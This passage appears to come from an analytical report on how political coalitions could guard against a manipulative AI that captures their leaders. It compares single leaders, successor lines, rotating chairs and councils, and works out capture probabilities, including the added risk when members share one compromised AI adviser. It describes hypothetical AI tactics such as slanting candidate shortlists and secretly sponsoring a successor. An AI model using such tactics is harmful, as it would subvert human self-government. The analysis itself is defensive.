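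A shortlist can still matter a lot because voters may not notice who is missing, as with the Dutch chatbots that hardly ever mentioned some parties. An AI could steer a fair vote towards a weak leader by suggesting four respectable people and leaving out the most capable person.

### One leader, a line of successors, a rotating chair or a council

The table compares four ways to lead a coalition. Its entries are judgements based on the cases above, and no study has tested them against an AI.

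| Form | Speed | Resistance to capture | Resistance to smears | Clarity to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leader | High | Low | Low | High |
| Named line of successors | High, even after a loss | Low, but a captured leader is easier to replace | Fair | High |
| Rotating chair | Fair | Fair, since a captured chair soon leaves | Fair | Low |
| Council | Low | High if members are independent | High | Low without a spokesperson |

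A line of successors places little burden on the coalition while the leader is in place, and it removes the need to bargain in the middle of a crisis. The members have to agree on the order in advance and stick to it, which Mahathir's coalition did not. Naming a successor publicly is risky, because an AI that had secretly sponsored the second person in line would only need to bring down the first. Members could keep the order sealed, but then the public might doubt that the person who emerged was the agreed successor.

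A rotating chair spares rivals from choosing a single winner. Switzerland's seven-member government has long had a new president each year. Yugoslavia also had a rotating presidency, but in May 1991 Serbia and its allies blocked the Croatian member, Stipe Mesić, from taking his scheduled turn. The country went without a head of state for about six weeks as war approached. The handover has to be automatic, because members could use a confirmation vote to block the next chair. Even then, an AI that had captured one member could wait for that member's turn before acting.

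A council makes capture harder because the AI must win over several people. If each of five members has a 10 per cent chance of being captured, and the captures are independent, the chances are:

- exactly three captured: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081
- exactly four captured: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045
- all five captured: 0.1⁵ = 0.00001

These add up to about 0.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single leader. But the chance that at least one of the five is captured is about 41 per cent. One captured member can leak the council's plans, and can also block its decisions if each member has a veto. A council therefore protects a coalition against bad decisions much better than against spying or delay, and it should decide by majority.

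### When the members share an AI adviser

If all five members took advice from the same AI system, the captures would no longer be independent. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that this system is compromised, in which case it captures everyone who uses it. If it isn't, each member has about a 5.3 per cent chance of being captured in some other way. Each member's overall risk is still 10 per cent, but the risk of a captured majority rises to about 5.1 per cent.

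| Arrangement | Chance that the AI controls decisions |
|---|---|
| One leader | 10% |
| Five members, captured independently | 0.9% |
| Five members using three AI systems, split two, two and one | 2.3% |
| Five members using the same AI system | 5.1% |

Adding members doesn't solve this if they all share an adviser, because one compromised system would capture them all at once. A council of nine would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of a captured majority if its members were captured independently, but with a shared adviser the risk would still be about 5 per cent.

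Using several systems helps more, as the third row shows, but that row assumes each system fails independently. Systems from different companies may share training data, software or a cloud provider, and the manipulative AI might have tampered with more than one. On the other hand, the example exaggerates the danger for members with strong views and good staff, because a real adviser wouldn't steer everyone who used it.

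A council of five could reduce the risk by making sure no single AI system advises three of its members. The limit would also have to cover the staff who write the members' briefings.
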